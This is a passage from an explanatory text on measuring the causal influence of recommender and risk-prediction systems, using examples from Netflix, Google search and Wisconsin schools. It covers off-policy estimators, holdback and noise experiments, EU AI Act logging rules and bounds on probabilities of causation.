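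Small propensities (low probabilities of showing an option) still make estimates noisy. In the original example with 100 showings of B, the plain estimate for B has a standard error (a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate) of about 6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for A. If the site had shown B on only 1% of visits, B's standard error would be about 20 points, because each click would count as 100. Self-normalizing would reduce B's standard errors to about 5 and 15 points. Even with that reduction, B's 10-point lead over A in the original example is only about twice its standard error, so those 1,000 visits are fairly weak evidence that B is better.

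A common remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity. Suppose the site shows B ten times in 1,000 visits, with a propensity of 0.01, and gets 4 clicks. With a minimum of 0.05, each click counts as 20 instead of 100, so one lucky click changes the estimate less. But the plain estimate falls from 40% to 8%, which is far too low. Clipping usually biases a self-normalized estimate less, by giving too little weight to the kinds of visitor who rarely see the item.

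If the site never shows B to lukewarm visitors, no weighting can recover how they would respond to it. Their propensity for B is zero, so the log has no examples of them seeing B to weight. The same problem arises in the district that never gets a patrol, and in a hospital that treats every patient above a cut-off and nobody below it.

Many advertising systems have this problem because they always choose the same advertisement in the same situation. *Beyond IPS* (2026) develops a way to evaluate such systems without logged propensities. Its analysis assumes that the operator can run each new ranking method on the logged visits, and that people respond to a given advertisement the same way whichever method selected it. Even if both assumptions hold, a new method may select some advertisements unlike any in the log. Any estimate for those depends on a model's uncertain prediction of how people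 would respond.

### Netflix's measure of what an item adds

A good film can have a low click rate because a new model ranks it low. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that Netflix uses to separate an item's own contribution from the behaviour of its recommenders. Netflix randomizes some of its choices and records the probability of each one, then estimates how much engagement it would lose if an item were removed.

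Guo and colleagues call the method leave-one-out when the recommender makes its choice in one step. They imagine a second policy that leaves out one film and shows the recommender's second choice wherever that film would have come first. The random choices in the log sometimes match one policy or the other, so SNIPS can estimate engagement under both. The film's incrementality is the difference between the two estimates. They calculate it for each position on the screen and take a weighted sum.

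Suppose a comedy is the first choice on 100 of 1,000 visits. Half of those visitors would play it, and 45% would play the second choice if that appeared instead. Simply counting plays would attribute 50 to the comedy, but replacing it with the second choice would lose only 5.

Incrementality compares recommending one film with recommending another, rather than with recommending nothing, so it addresses a narrower question than whether the recommendation caused the viewing. It can also make a group of similar items look worthless. If two thrillers are perfect substitutes, each has an incrementality of zero because removing either one loses nothing, even though removing both might lose a lot.

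Large recommenders usually work in stages. One model picks a pool of candidates, and another ranks them, so an item can do badly because the first model rarely lets it through. To measure an item's contribution across all the stages, Guo and colleagues use

incrementality = irreplaceability × universality.

Universality is the share of sessions in which the item is a candidate. Irreplaceability is the engagement it adds in those sessions, estimated by comparing sessions that did and did not include it, weighted by their propensities. Suppose a row of silent films on the home page is a candidate in only 5% of sessions and adds 4 plays per 100 of them, while a row of popular dramas is a candidate in 60% and adds 0.5 plays per 100. The silent films are eight times as hard to replace, but they add 0.2 plays per 100 sessions overall, compared with 0.3 for the dramas.

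Multiplying the two factors keeps a niche row from looking bad merely because few people see it, provided that someone also looks at each factor separately. But low universality could mean either that the silent films interest very few people or that an early-stage model is wrongly excluding them.

An item that can appear in several positions needs a combined propensity, which is the chance that it appears in any of them. If an item has a 10% chance of selection at each of three positions, given that it hasn't already appeared, its combined propensity is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

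### How well the Netflix estimates match experiments

Guo and colleagues first tested leave-one-out in a simulation with 1,000 items, where they could calculate the true effect of removing each of two items. The estimates were close to the true effects when the simulated recommender predicted users' preferences well, and less accurate with more noise.

Eleven A/B tests provide a better check on the estimates calculated from logs. In these experiments, Netflix removed series of rows from the home page for randomly chosen users and measured how much engagement fell compared with other users. The estimates accounted for about 82% of the variation between the experimental effects (R² = 0.82). To reduce noise, the researchers used a self-normalized estimator, kept propensities between 0.0001 and 0.9999, and required at least 100 observations for each row.

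This is good evidence that the method can tell more valuable rows from less valuable ones, but weaker evidence that the size of each estimate is right. If R² comes from fitting a line through the results, as it usually does, estimates that were all twice the true effect would get the same score. There were also only 11 tests. With one data point per test, a rough 95% interval for R² would run from 0.45 to 0.95. The researchers tried several estimators before choosing one, and if they used the same 11 tests to choose it, the R² of 0.82 may be somewhat too high.

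All four authors were also evaluating their own system, since they worked at Netflix when they did the research. They present a few cases they consider representative, and outsiders can't verify the underlying data. Still, comparing estimates with randomized tests is a much more demanding check than most companies publish.

One case shows why it helps to record how outcomes become training labels. Netflix was tracking the incrementality of its content when one item's figure suddenly fell, while similar items stayed fairly stable. The investigation found that the recommender's training data had misattributed some of the item's positive labels. Guo and colleagues don't explain how the error arose or how much it had affected recommendations. Such errors can sustain themselves, because a model that receives too few positive labels for a film may show it less often, which gives the film fewer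 chances to earn them.

### What data-lineage standards add

Ana's record covers one exposure and one outcome. That outcome may then pass through several datasets and models, and data lineage tracks its path. Werder, Ramesh and Zhang, in *Establishing Data Provenance for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe data provenance as a record of where data came from and how it was processed, which people can follow forwards and backwards. If the film site discovers that it mislabelled clicks in June, it can trace those clicks forwards to every model that learned from them. The developers of version 13 can also trace any strange recommendations back to the data behind them.

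Lineage is especially useful when one system's output becomes another's input. In an example from Werder and colleagues, one algorithm classifies a scan as benign or malignant, and a second uses that classification to predict whether the patient will return to hospital. They also mention a system that seemed to recognize malignant tumours but had learned to detect the circle a radiologist had drawn on the scan. With a record of where the circle came from, the developers would have known that the system was partly predicting the radiologist's judgement.

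*PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a common vocabulary for such records. It describes provenance with three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organization or piece of software with some responsibility for what happens.

In Ana's case, a scoring activity used her profile and model version 12 and generated a ranked list. Later, a training activity used a dataset containing her click and generated version 13. The film site is the agent responsible for both activities. The standard also lets users add their own fields, so the operator could attach the propensity to the scoring activity. It can also describe the provenance of a provenance record, which would help if someone later changed the rule linking clicks to exposures.

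Different organizations can exchange records in this form, so a hospital could trace a prediction back through software from several suppliers. The standard doesn't require anyone to save a propensity or observe what happens without the system.

A complete lineage also doesn't establish cause. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced a painting, but we wouldn't normally say that the painting derives from that paint. Derivation requires some influence as well as a chain of use and production, and W3C's standard leaves others to decide whether there was any. Similarly, version 13 was trained on a dataset containing Ana's click, but it might make the same predictions if the click had been left out.

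The link between a recommendation and a click is even harder to establish, because a person decides whether to click. The lineage of Ana's click would be the same whether or not she had already planned to watch the film.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and certain systems in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary film recommender would not normally be in either group.

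These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, starts them on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already in use by then generally must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

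The amendment does not change the wording of the articles on logging and feedback loops, but it allows the Commission to limit specific requirements for Annex I products if other EU law already provides equivalent protection. Some products may therefore have narrower duties.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must technically allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". They must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the systems after release, and to the monitoring of their operation by the organizations that use them.

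The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The article doesn't mention propensities, withheld actions or what would have happened without the system, so an operator might comply and still be unable to estimate the system's influence.

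*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people work with a high-risk system. Such logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear responsibilities or poor human oversight. Article 12 is broadly worded, and regulators may not share this interpretation. Causal analysis does need more than technical logs, however, since a log of a hospital's risk scores is of limited use without a record of what doctors saw and did.

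The European Commission's *Article 15* page, which deals with accuracy and robustness, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove, or at least minimize, the risk that possibly biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs. They must also take suitable steps against any such loops that remain.

This would plausibly cover predictive policing software that keeps learning from the crimes found by the patrols it directs. The text doesn't make clear whether a risk score "continues to learn" if a hospital retrains it once a year and releases it as a new version. A model that never changes can also affect its own inputs. For example, its score may lead a doctor to lower a patient's blood pressure, which the model then uses to calculate the next score. The duty on feedback loops doesn't seem to apply to that model, but the article's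 general requirements for accuracy and robustness do.

The general requirements may not catch a self-fulfilling prediction either. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. The retrained radiotherapy model kept scoring well while it did harm, so there was no such disruption.

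## Random experiments that measure a system's own influence

The most dependable way to measure a system's influence is to vary its behaviour at random and compare the results. An operator can withhold the system's action from some people, or add a little random noise to its predictions. Outsiders can sometimes experiment too, by changing what volunteers see on their own screens.

### Choosing what to withhold and from whom

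A holdback compares average outcomes with and without the system's action, so what it measures depends on what the operator withholds. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, describe a 60-day Netflix holdback with 8.56 million subscribers in early 2025. The control group kept the recommender that Netflix had at the start, while the treatment group got each update as the company released it. The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37%. About 80% of Netflix viewing comes through recommendations, but this experiment can't show how much of that viewing the recommendations cause, because both groups had a recommender throughout.

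The operator also has to decide what to randomize. Suppose Ana visits a site daily, and it recommends the same podcast on all but a random tenth of her visits. If she doesn't see the recommendation on Monday, she sees it on Tuesday, so comparing the weeks after visits with and without it would show almost no effect. Withholding the recommendation from some users for the whole week would avoid this problem.

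| Unit | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One visit | The effect of one recommendation, given all the others | The user may see the item on another visit |
| One user | The combined effect of many recommendations on that user | Users may influence each other |
| A group, such as a hospital or country | The effect on the whole group, including influence between its members | There are few groups, so chance differences matter more |

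A doctor who sees risk scores for half of her patients may learn which signs to look for and change how she treats the other half. Randomizing doctors instead of patients avoids this, but patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. The trial then needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients, where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between doctors. With 100 patients per doctor and a ρ of 0.05, it needs about six times as many.

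Detecting small effects also requires large groups. Fewer than 200 users per group would usually be enough to detect a rise in the click rate from 45% to 60%, but a rise of one percentage point takes about 40,000 per group. Everyone in the holdback goes without any benefit the system provides.

### When the two groups affect each other

A holdback mismeasures a system's influence if the treatment of one group changes the outcomes of the other. Suppose 60% of users reach a film when a site recommends it, and 40% would reach it if the site had no recommender. During the test, recommendations push the film up the site's "most watched" list, where some of the holdback group find it, so 45% of that group reach it. The test measures an effect of 15 percentage points, but removing the recommender would lower the share of users who reach the film by 20.

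Contamination can also exaggerate an effect. If a site recommends a concert with few seats, users who see the recommendation may buy all the tickets before the holdback group can. The recommendation then appears to have caused every sale, even if the concert would have sold out anyway.

Groups can also affect each other through training data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. Suppose a new recommender tries out recent films, while the old one recommends a film only after it has many clicks. If both learn from the same log, the new recommender's users supply those clicks, and the old one starts recommending good films it would not have found by itself. The test then understates the benefit of switching to the new recommender.

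Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items that appeared gradually. Sharing data biased most of the comparisons. In the worst cases, it made one recommender's users appear to choose items almost ten times as often as they would have if everyone had used that recommender.

They tested three remedies:

- **Separate the data.** Each recommender trains only on its own group's behaviour. Both then have less to learn from, and one that serves a 5% holdback gets a nineteenth as much data as the other. The operator can make the comparison fairer by using two equally small groups and leaving everyone else out of it.
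- **Separate the items too.** Each recommender also gets its own part of the catalogue. This reduced bias most in the main simulations, but recommenders may perform worse with fewer items.
- **Randomize clusters.** The operator assigns whole groups of users with similar tastes to one recommender. This reduced bias least and gave less precise estimates, but it didn't deprive either recommender of data.

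A test on a large recommender provides some evidence of the problem in practice. The operator promoted recently published content in some countries but not in others. Among the untreated countries, engagement with recent content tended to rise more where users had previously engaged with much the same content as users in treated countries. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous evidence, and similar countries might have changed together for other reasons. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) points out that isolating the two groups completely is often infeasible.

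### Why short tests miss slow changes

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 experts, reports that tests on online platforms typically last between three days and three months. The experts said that a change in how a social media site ranks content can take about a month to reach half of its final effect on daily use. If the remaining half of the effect keeps halving every month, a one-week test captures about 15% of the final effect and a two-month test captures 75%.

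Changes in taste may be even slower, because each recommendation shifts a person's taste only slightly and later recommendations build on that shift. If a site has spent years teaching Ana to like comedies, withholding its recommendations for a week won't show what she would have liked otherwise. To find that out, the site would have to withhold recommendations from some new users, starting with their first visit, and follow them for a long time. Sigerson and colleagues cover use and retention rather than taste, so their evidence is only a rough guide to how long this would take.

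A longer test usually changes the size of an effect but not its direction. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But two months is still short, and effects sometimes reverse. When Facebook removed several quality filters, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. YouTube found that ranking "trashy" videos lower reduced viewing by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months viewing had risen above the comparison group's.

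Short tests can also mislead because some users leave faster than others, as *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) explains. Suppose 100 casual users and 10 enthusiasts join a site each month. Half of the casual users and 2% of the enthusiasts leave each month, so the site settles at 200 casual users and 500 enthusiasts. A new recommender lowers the monthly departure rate to 40% for casual users but raises it to 3% for enthusiasts. In the first month, 15 fewer people leave, which looks like an improvement. In the long run, the site has 250 casual users but only 333 enthusiasts, a net loss of 117 people.

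A one-week test includes every daily visitor but only about a quarter of those who come once a month, so it mostly measures the effect on frequent users. A longer test includes more infrequent users, but the system may change while it runs. The Netflix treatment group received a series of updates, so its result doesn't show the effect of any single update.

Early results can also understate a benefit. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a test of podcast recommendations chosen to increase long-term listening. In the eighth week, podcast listening was 1.7% higher than with recommendations chosen to increase immediate listening, and the paper warns that early measurements might severely underestimate such effects.

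*SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, observes that companies learn nothing from most long holdbacks. It recommends running one only when there is a strong reason to expect users' responses to change over time.

### When withholding is unethical

As the heart attack example showed, withholding a risk score is hard to justify once doctors know that using it prevents serious illness, unless patients get something comparable in its place. Even when doctors are unsure whether a score helps, someone independent should check the results as they arrive and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. Deploying a score without a trial can also harm patients. In the radiotherapy example, a trial could have revealed the extra deaths before the policy applied to everyone.

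Scarcity can make withholding more acceptable. If a hospital has 50 places on a treatment programme and 100 equally suitable patients, 50 must go without. A lottery is a fair way to choose who gets a place, and it also creates a holdback. Similarly, a hospital group that can't install new software everywhere at once can randomize which hospitals get it first.

Withholding an action can remove a protection, so the operator also has to ask what the action protected people from. The Facebook test withheld filters against low-quality content, so its holdback group saw more clickbait for up to two years.

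### Adding noise to predictions

Sometimes an operator can't switch a predictor off, because other software depends on its output and nobody knows what that software should do without it. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding a little random noise to the predictions and checking whether the noise affects later predictions.

One example is a search engine that predicts whether a page is "newsy". Its model has learned that newsy pages get more clicks. If the search engine features a page because its score is high, the page gets more clicks, which raises its next score.

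Let ŷ₁ be today's prediction for a page and ŷ₂ the next one. We write ŷ₂[a] for what the next prediction would be if the operator published the value a today, and ŷ₂[∅] for what it would be if the operator had published nothing. Feedback is the difference that publishing makes:

feedback = ŷ₂[ŷ₁] − ŷ₂[∅].

To measure how publishing a score affects the next prediction, Wager and colleagues publish ŷ₁ + ν, where ŷ₁ is the predicted score and ν is random noise that averages zero. Comparing a page's scores from one day to the next isn't enough, because both may be high due to an outside event such as an election. The noise is unrelated to the election, so if it correlates with the next prediction by more than chance, publishing the score must have affected that prediction.

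In the simplest case, raising the published prediction by one unit raises the next prediction by β units. The operator estimates β by regressing the next prediction on the noise, which gives

β̂ = Cov(ŷ₂, ν) / Var(ν).

If β is 0.2, pages that happen to get an extra 0.1 today will score 0.02 higher next time, on average. The standard error of the estimate is approximately

s / (σ√n),

where s is the natural spread (standard deviation) of the next predictions, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and n is the number of cases. With 100,000 cases, a natural spread of 1 and noise of 0.1, the standard error is 1 / (0.1 × 316), or about 0.03. A β of 0.2 would be easy to detect, but a β of 0.03 could easily be chance.

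Doubling the noise would halve the standard error, but would also make the published predictions less accurate. Analysts can reduce the standard error without adding more noise by using today's prediction to estimate the next one, then analysing only the difference between that estimate and the actual next prediction. If this removes three quarters of the variance in the next predictions, their standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5 and the standard error halves, as it would with four times as many cases.

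Feedback can be nonlinear. For example, if a search engine featured every page that scored above zero, the next score would jump at that point. Wager and colleagues extend the method to estimate a curve f(a), the amount that publishing a prediction a adds to the next prediction. The method uses small amounts of noise to estimate how the curve changes near each prediction, then combines these local changes across many cases.

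### What the noise can and cannot detect

The main advantage of adding noise is that nobody has to know in advance how feedback occurs. The newsiness score might affect the page's position, another model's input or an editor's choice. If the noise changes the next prediction through any of these routes, the regression can detect it.

But this experiment can't recover the constant part of the effect. Suppose the search engine puts a "reviewed" label on every page it scores, and the label raises each page's next score by 0.5, whatever the current score is. Pages with positive and negative noise get the same increase, so the estimate of β is zero. Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero by convention. Measuring the constant would require leaving some pages without a published score.

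The noise must also be large enough to change what happens. If doctors treat every patient with a predicted risk above 50%, researchers can't use noise of up to one percentage point to learn how treatment affects someone with a risk of 20%. For patients whose predicted risk is close to 50%, the noise may determine who gets treated, so it needs the same ethical scrutiny as a holdback.

The method also assumes that noise added to one case doesn't affect another. In search results, moving one page up moves another down. If clicks go to whichever page ranks higher, adding noise to individual scores will show a strong effect, although raising every score by the same amount would leave the order and the clicks unchanged.

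Feedback in this sense is a prediction's effect on the next prediction. A risk score might lead to a treatment that saves a patient without changing any of the readings used for the next score. The operator would have to regress survival on the noise to detect this effect.

In their pilot, Wager and colleagues tested the method on feedback they had simulated, not on a live system. They took about 100,000 records from the logs of a search engine's classifier, used half to fit the model and added artificial feedback to the rest. About half a dozen rules raised some of a page's features after it received a positive score. Over five simulated periods, with noise of 0.1, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback, though not perfectly. The test was fairly demanding because the rules didn't match the method's assumptions, but real feedback could still be harder to detect.

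### Experiments by outsiders

A regulator may want to know how much a platform influences people without relying on the platform to run the experiment. Performative power is a measure of that influence. It is the largest average change in people's outcomes that the platform could cause by switching from its current action to another in a specified set:

PP = max over a in A of the average over q of E|z_a₀(q) − z_a(q)|.

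Here a₀ is the current action, A is the set of alternatives, and z_a(q) is the outcome for a person or search q under action a. Because of the vertical bars, increases and decreases both count as positive changes. The answer depends on which alternatives A includes, so investigators have to choose them carefully.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much a search engine can redirect clicks by rearranging its results. They built a browser extension, Powermeter, and recruited 85 volunteers to use it. For each new search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two results, hide advertisements or shopping boxes, or combine these changes. It did this in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites people visited.

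Over five months, the volunteers made 56,971 clicks. The researchers analysed 45,625 after removing those from each person's first four days and those where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. Almost 99% were on Google.

| Position of Google's original first result | Share of clicks it received |
|---|---|
| First | 43% |
| Second, after a swap | 24% |
| Third, after a swap | 16% |

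Moving the result down one place reduced its clicks by 44%, and moving it down two places reduced them by about 63%. Whichever result came first got the most clicks, so a log from any of these arrangements would have seemed to confirm that its order was right. But Google's original first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there, which suggests that the original order also reflected relevance.

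The extension could test only small changes, but these are enough to give a lower bound on performative power. Moving the first result to third place reduced its average click rate by 27 percentage points. In some searches, the move may have gained the result a click. If it lost 35 clicks per hundred searches and gained 8, the net loss would be 27, but 43 outcomes would have changed. Performative power includes all 43, so it can't be less than the net change. It is also the maximum over all the rearrangements Google could make, so allowing larger ones could only increase it. Google's performative power over clicks on the first result is therefore at least 0.27 for these searches, apart from sampling error.

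### From search results to market power

The European Commission's case against Google over its comparison shopping service motivated the study. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring that service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google had moved rival services down its results, often by several places, and displayed its own in prominent boxes.

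To imitate both changes, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues looked at searches where a shopping box normally appeared. Showing the box and any advertisements and moving the first result down one place reduced that result's clicks by 66%, compared with a page where the extension had hidden the box and advertisements. This figure is less certain than the main results because these searches produced only 3.2% of all clicks, or about 1,460, spread over seven arrangements.

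In their example, a shopping site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those come when the site is in one of the top two results. If rearranging the results page cuts clicks on those two results by 53%, Google can redirect 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's visitors. The 53% assumes that the effect on both results is a fifth smaller than the 66% measured for the first one. An investigator could use the experiment this way, but the 30% doesn't measure any real site's dependence on Google.

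The researchers recruited the volunteers through personal contacts and email, so they may not represent search users in general. The 45,625 clicks also came from only 85 people, so they give less information about the public than the same number of clicks from thousands of people would. The Commission's case documents, however, report a similar loss for a move of two places in the United Kingdom. The Bing results came from only about 600 searches.

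The study assumes that changing one search doesn't affect how people use later results. Larger changes could break this assumption if people noticed them and stopped trusting the search engine. A previous experiment on Bing, described in the Commission's case, had to stop after a week because users noticed the poorer results. The study measures the immediate effect of position, but users might learn to scroll further if a search engine permanently put good results lower down.

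### Did exposure cause this particular click?

All three designs measure average effects, but a court, a patient or an advertiser may ask about a single outcome. Section one gave the limits for a click when 60% of exposed users and 45% of the holdback reach an item. We can derive those limits from the four kinds of user described there.

Let d be the share of users whom exposure deters, meaning that they reach the item only if the site doesn't show it. The 45% who reach it without exposure are these users plus those who reach it either way. So the share who reach it either way is 0.45 − d. Taking them away from the 60% who click when exposed leaves

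0.60 − (0.45 − d) = 0.15 + d

who need the exposure. The probability that a given exposed click needed the exposure is therefore

PN = (0.15 + d) / 0.60.

This is 25% only if d is zero, meaning exposure never deters anyone. If it deters 5% of users, the figure is 33%. Anyone exposure deters must be among the 40% who don't click when exposed, so d can't exceed 0.40, which gives the upper limit of about 92%.

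More generally, if p₁ is the rate with exposure and p₀ the rate without it, Tian and Pearl show that

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

These limits assume that we know both rates exactly. With 1,000 users in each group, chance could easily move the lower limit of 25% by six points in either direction.

For some outcomes, the lower limit is high enough to matter. In the heart attack example, 50% of high-risk patients have a heart attack without the score and 20% have one with it. If a high-risk patient in the holdback has a heart attack, the probability that using the score would have prevented it is at least 0.30/0.50, or 60%.

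Information about the person can narrow the range, as Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, shows. In the first section's example, 80% of keen users reach the item with exposure and 75% without it. For lukewarm users, the rates are 40% and 15%. Applying the formula to each group gives these limits:

| Users | Clicks when exposed | Clicks that needed exposure | Share |
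|---|---|---|---|
| 500 keen | 400 | 25 to 125 | 6% to 31% |
| 500 lukewarm | 200 | 125 to 200 | 63% to 100% |
| All 1,000 | 600 | 150 to 325 | 25% to 54% |

Knowing how interested users were lowers the overall upper limit from 92% to 54%. It also makes the answer for one person more useful. If Ana was very interested, she would probably have reached the item anyway, whereas a mildly interested user probably needed the recommendation. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) reports that even partial knowledge of how the variables affect each other can narrow the limits further.

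Combining an experiment with ordinary records can sometimes settle the question. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a man who died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomized trial, 1.6% of patients given the drug died, compared with 1.4% of those not given it. Based on the trial alone, the probability that the drug was necessary for a given death could be as low as 12.5%.

Outside the trial, half of the patients chose to take the drug. Of these, 0.2% died, compared with 2.8% of those who avoided it. Deaths among the avoiders therefore amounted to 1.4% of all patients. According to the trial, the same share of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. The avoiders account for all of those deaths, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug must have caused the man's death.

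Tian and Pearl chose these numbers to make the result exact, and a small error would weaken it considerably. If the true death rate without the drug were 1.45% instead of 1.4%, the probability that the drug caused his death could be as low as 50%.

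## Inferring influence from data already collected

Often nobody ran an experiment, so an analyst has only the system's records. The analyst can sometimes infer from them how much the system influenced outcomes, but only by making assumptions that the records can't confirm.

### Why the same records fit different causes

Suppose a bank predicts default risk from debt alone, adding 2 percentage points for every €1,000 a borrower owes. Its predictions are perfectly calibrated, so 20% of people who owe €10,000 default. Let x be the debt in thousands of euros, ŷ the predicted risk and y the actual default rate, both in percentage points. Two explanations fit the bank's records:

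y = 2x

y = x + 0.5ŷ

In the first equation, the prediction has no effect. In the second, half of the defaults happen because the bank charges higher interest to people it considers risky. Since ŷ always equals 2x, the two equations give the same default rate for every borrower, and collecting more records wouldn't show which is correct. But if the bank switched to a model that predicted 10% for someone who owes €10,000, the first equation would still give a 20% default rate, while the second would give 15%.

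Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever predictions are a fixed function of people's features, unless the analyst makes further assumptions. They describe three conditions under which an analyst can use the records to separate the effect of the predictions from that of the features. In their method, "predicting from predictions", the analyst trains a second model to predict each person's outcome from their features and the prediction they received. An operator can then enter a planned model's predictions into this second model to estimate the outcomes before releasing the planned model.

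### Three conditions that separate the explanations

The simplest condition is randomness in the predictions. If some borrowers who owe €10,000 happened to get a prediction of 15% and others 25%, the first equation implies that both groups default at a rate of 20%, while the second implies rates of 17.5% and 22.5%. This works like adding noise in an experiment, except that the noise may already be there, for instance because the operator added it to protect privacy.

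Existing noise reveals only the effect of predictions that the old model could have given to the same people. If the noise never exceeded 5 points, the records provide little evidence about the effect of a new model that would lower someone's predicted risk by 15 points. Many systems also have no noise. A bank that randomized its predictions would be setting interest rates partly by chance, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say lending rules currently prevent.

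Another condition is that the prediction function is more complex than the features' direct effect on the outcome. Suppose the bank's formula is ŷ = x + 0.1x², and the true default rate is still x + 0.5ŷ. Substituting the formula gives

y = 1.5x + 0.05x².

If the direct effect of debt is linear, the curve in the default rate must come from the prediction. That curve is half the size of the one in the bank's formula, so each extra point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate.

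This requires the analyst to know that debt's direct effect is linear and that an extra point of predicted risk affects everyone equally. The first requirement is hard to defend in practice, because developers use flexible models when they expect complicated relationships, and the curves in a good model will mostly match real ones. If debt's direct effect is curved, the analyst will mistake part of it for the bank's influence. The requirement is easier to meet when the model has quirks that don't match any real relationship.

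Analysts can also use the records to separate the explanations if the prediction is a label and the features vary continuously. Suppose the bank calls borrowers "risky" if they owe more than €10,000 and "safe" otherwise. People who owe €9,990 and €10,010 are nearly alike, so a jump in the default rate at the cut-off suggests that the label caused it. This inference requires everything else that affects default to change smoothly at that point. Applying the result to people who owe €30,000 also requires assuming that the label affects them in the same way.

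Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census records with real features, such as age and education, but simulated the influence of the predictions. When none of the conditions held, the second model attributed the entire outcome to the prediction. In the bank example, the equivalent result would be y = ŷ, which also fits the records perfectly. On outcomes produced under a different predictor, the second model did worse than a model that didn't use predictions as an input.

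The researchers then added noise to the predictions, made the predictor more complex, or rounded its output to discrete values. Each change let the second model do about as well as one trained on data from the new predictor. With 200,000 records, even a little noise was enough. With 5,000, the errors grew as the new predictions moved further from the old ones. The researchers recommend the method for gradual updates rather than large changes.

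The experiments show that the method works on data the researchers built to meet its conditions, but a bank's records may not meet them. The method also assumes that predictions change only the outcome, not the features, and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else.

### A risk threshold in Wisconsin's schools

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system estimated each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, using over 40 features such as attendance, test scores and school size, and labelled the pupil's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first, so a high-risk label should have been self-negating, prompting help that made graduation more likely.

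In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined whether a system that predicted pupils' risk of dropping out had itself affected graduation. Fewer than 70% of the pupils it labelled high-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and nearly 97% of low-risk pupils. These differences do not show whether the system had an effect, because it had labelled pupils high-risk when they already seemed likely to drop out.

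The researchers instead used the system's cut-off. The system added a margin of error, usually about 0.03, to each pupil's estimated chance of graduating, and labelled the pupil high-risk if the total was below 0.785. A pupil with a total of 0.784 was labelled high-risk and one with 0.786 was labelled moderate-risk, although the two were almost equally likely to graduate.

The researchers used a regression discontinuity design. They took the 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. They included only districts that had logged on to the system at least once a year, because a label can't affect pupils if nobody sees it.

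| Change in label | Pupils near the cut-off | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Both estimates suggest a benefit, but both are also compatible with no effect or a small harm. An increase of 4.8 points would matter a great deal because, according to Perdomo and colleagues, it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

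The design passed two standard checks. Pupils did not bunch on one side of the cut-off, as they might if someone had adjusted scores to get a particular label. Pupils on the two sides also had similar attendance, backgrounds and schools. These checks make a hidden difference between the two groups less likely but can't rule one out.

Perdomo and colleagues also call their conclusions robust to the width of the window around the cut-off. That is true of the uncertainty, but less so of the size of the effect. The estimate for the high-risk label was 5.7 points when they halved the window and 2.4 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 7.3, when they doubled it. The wider window includes more pupils but relies more on the straight lines being right. An effect of 2 or 3 points seems as believable as one of 5.

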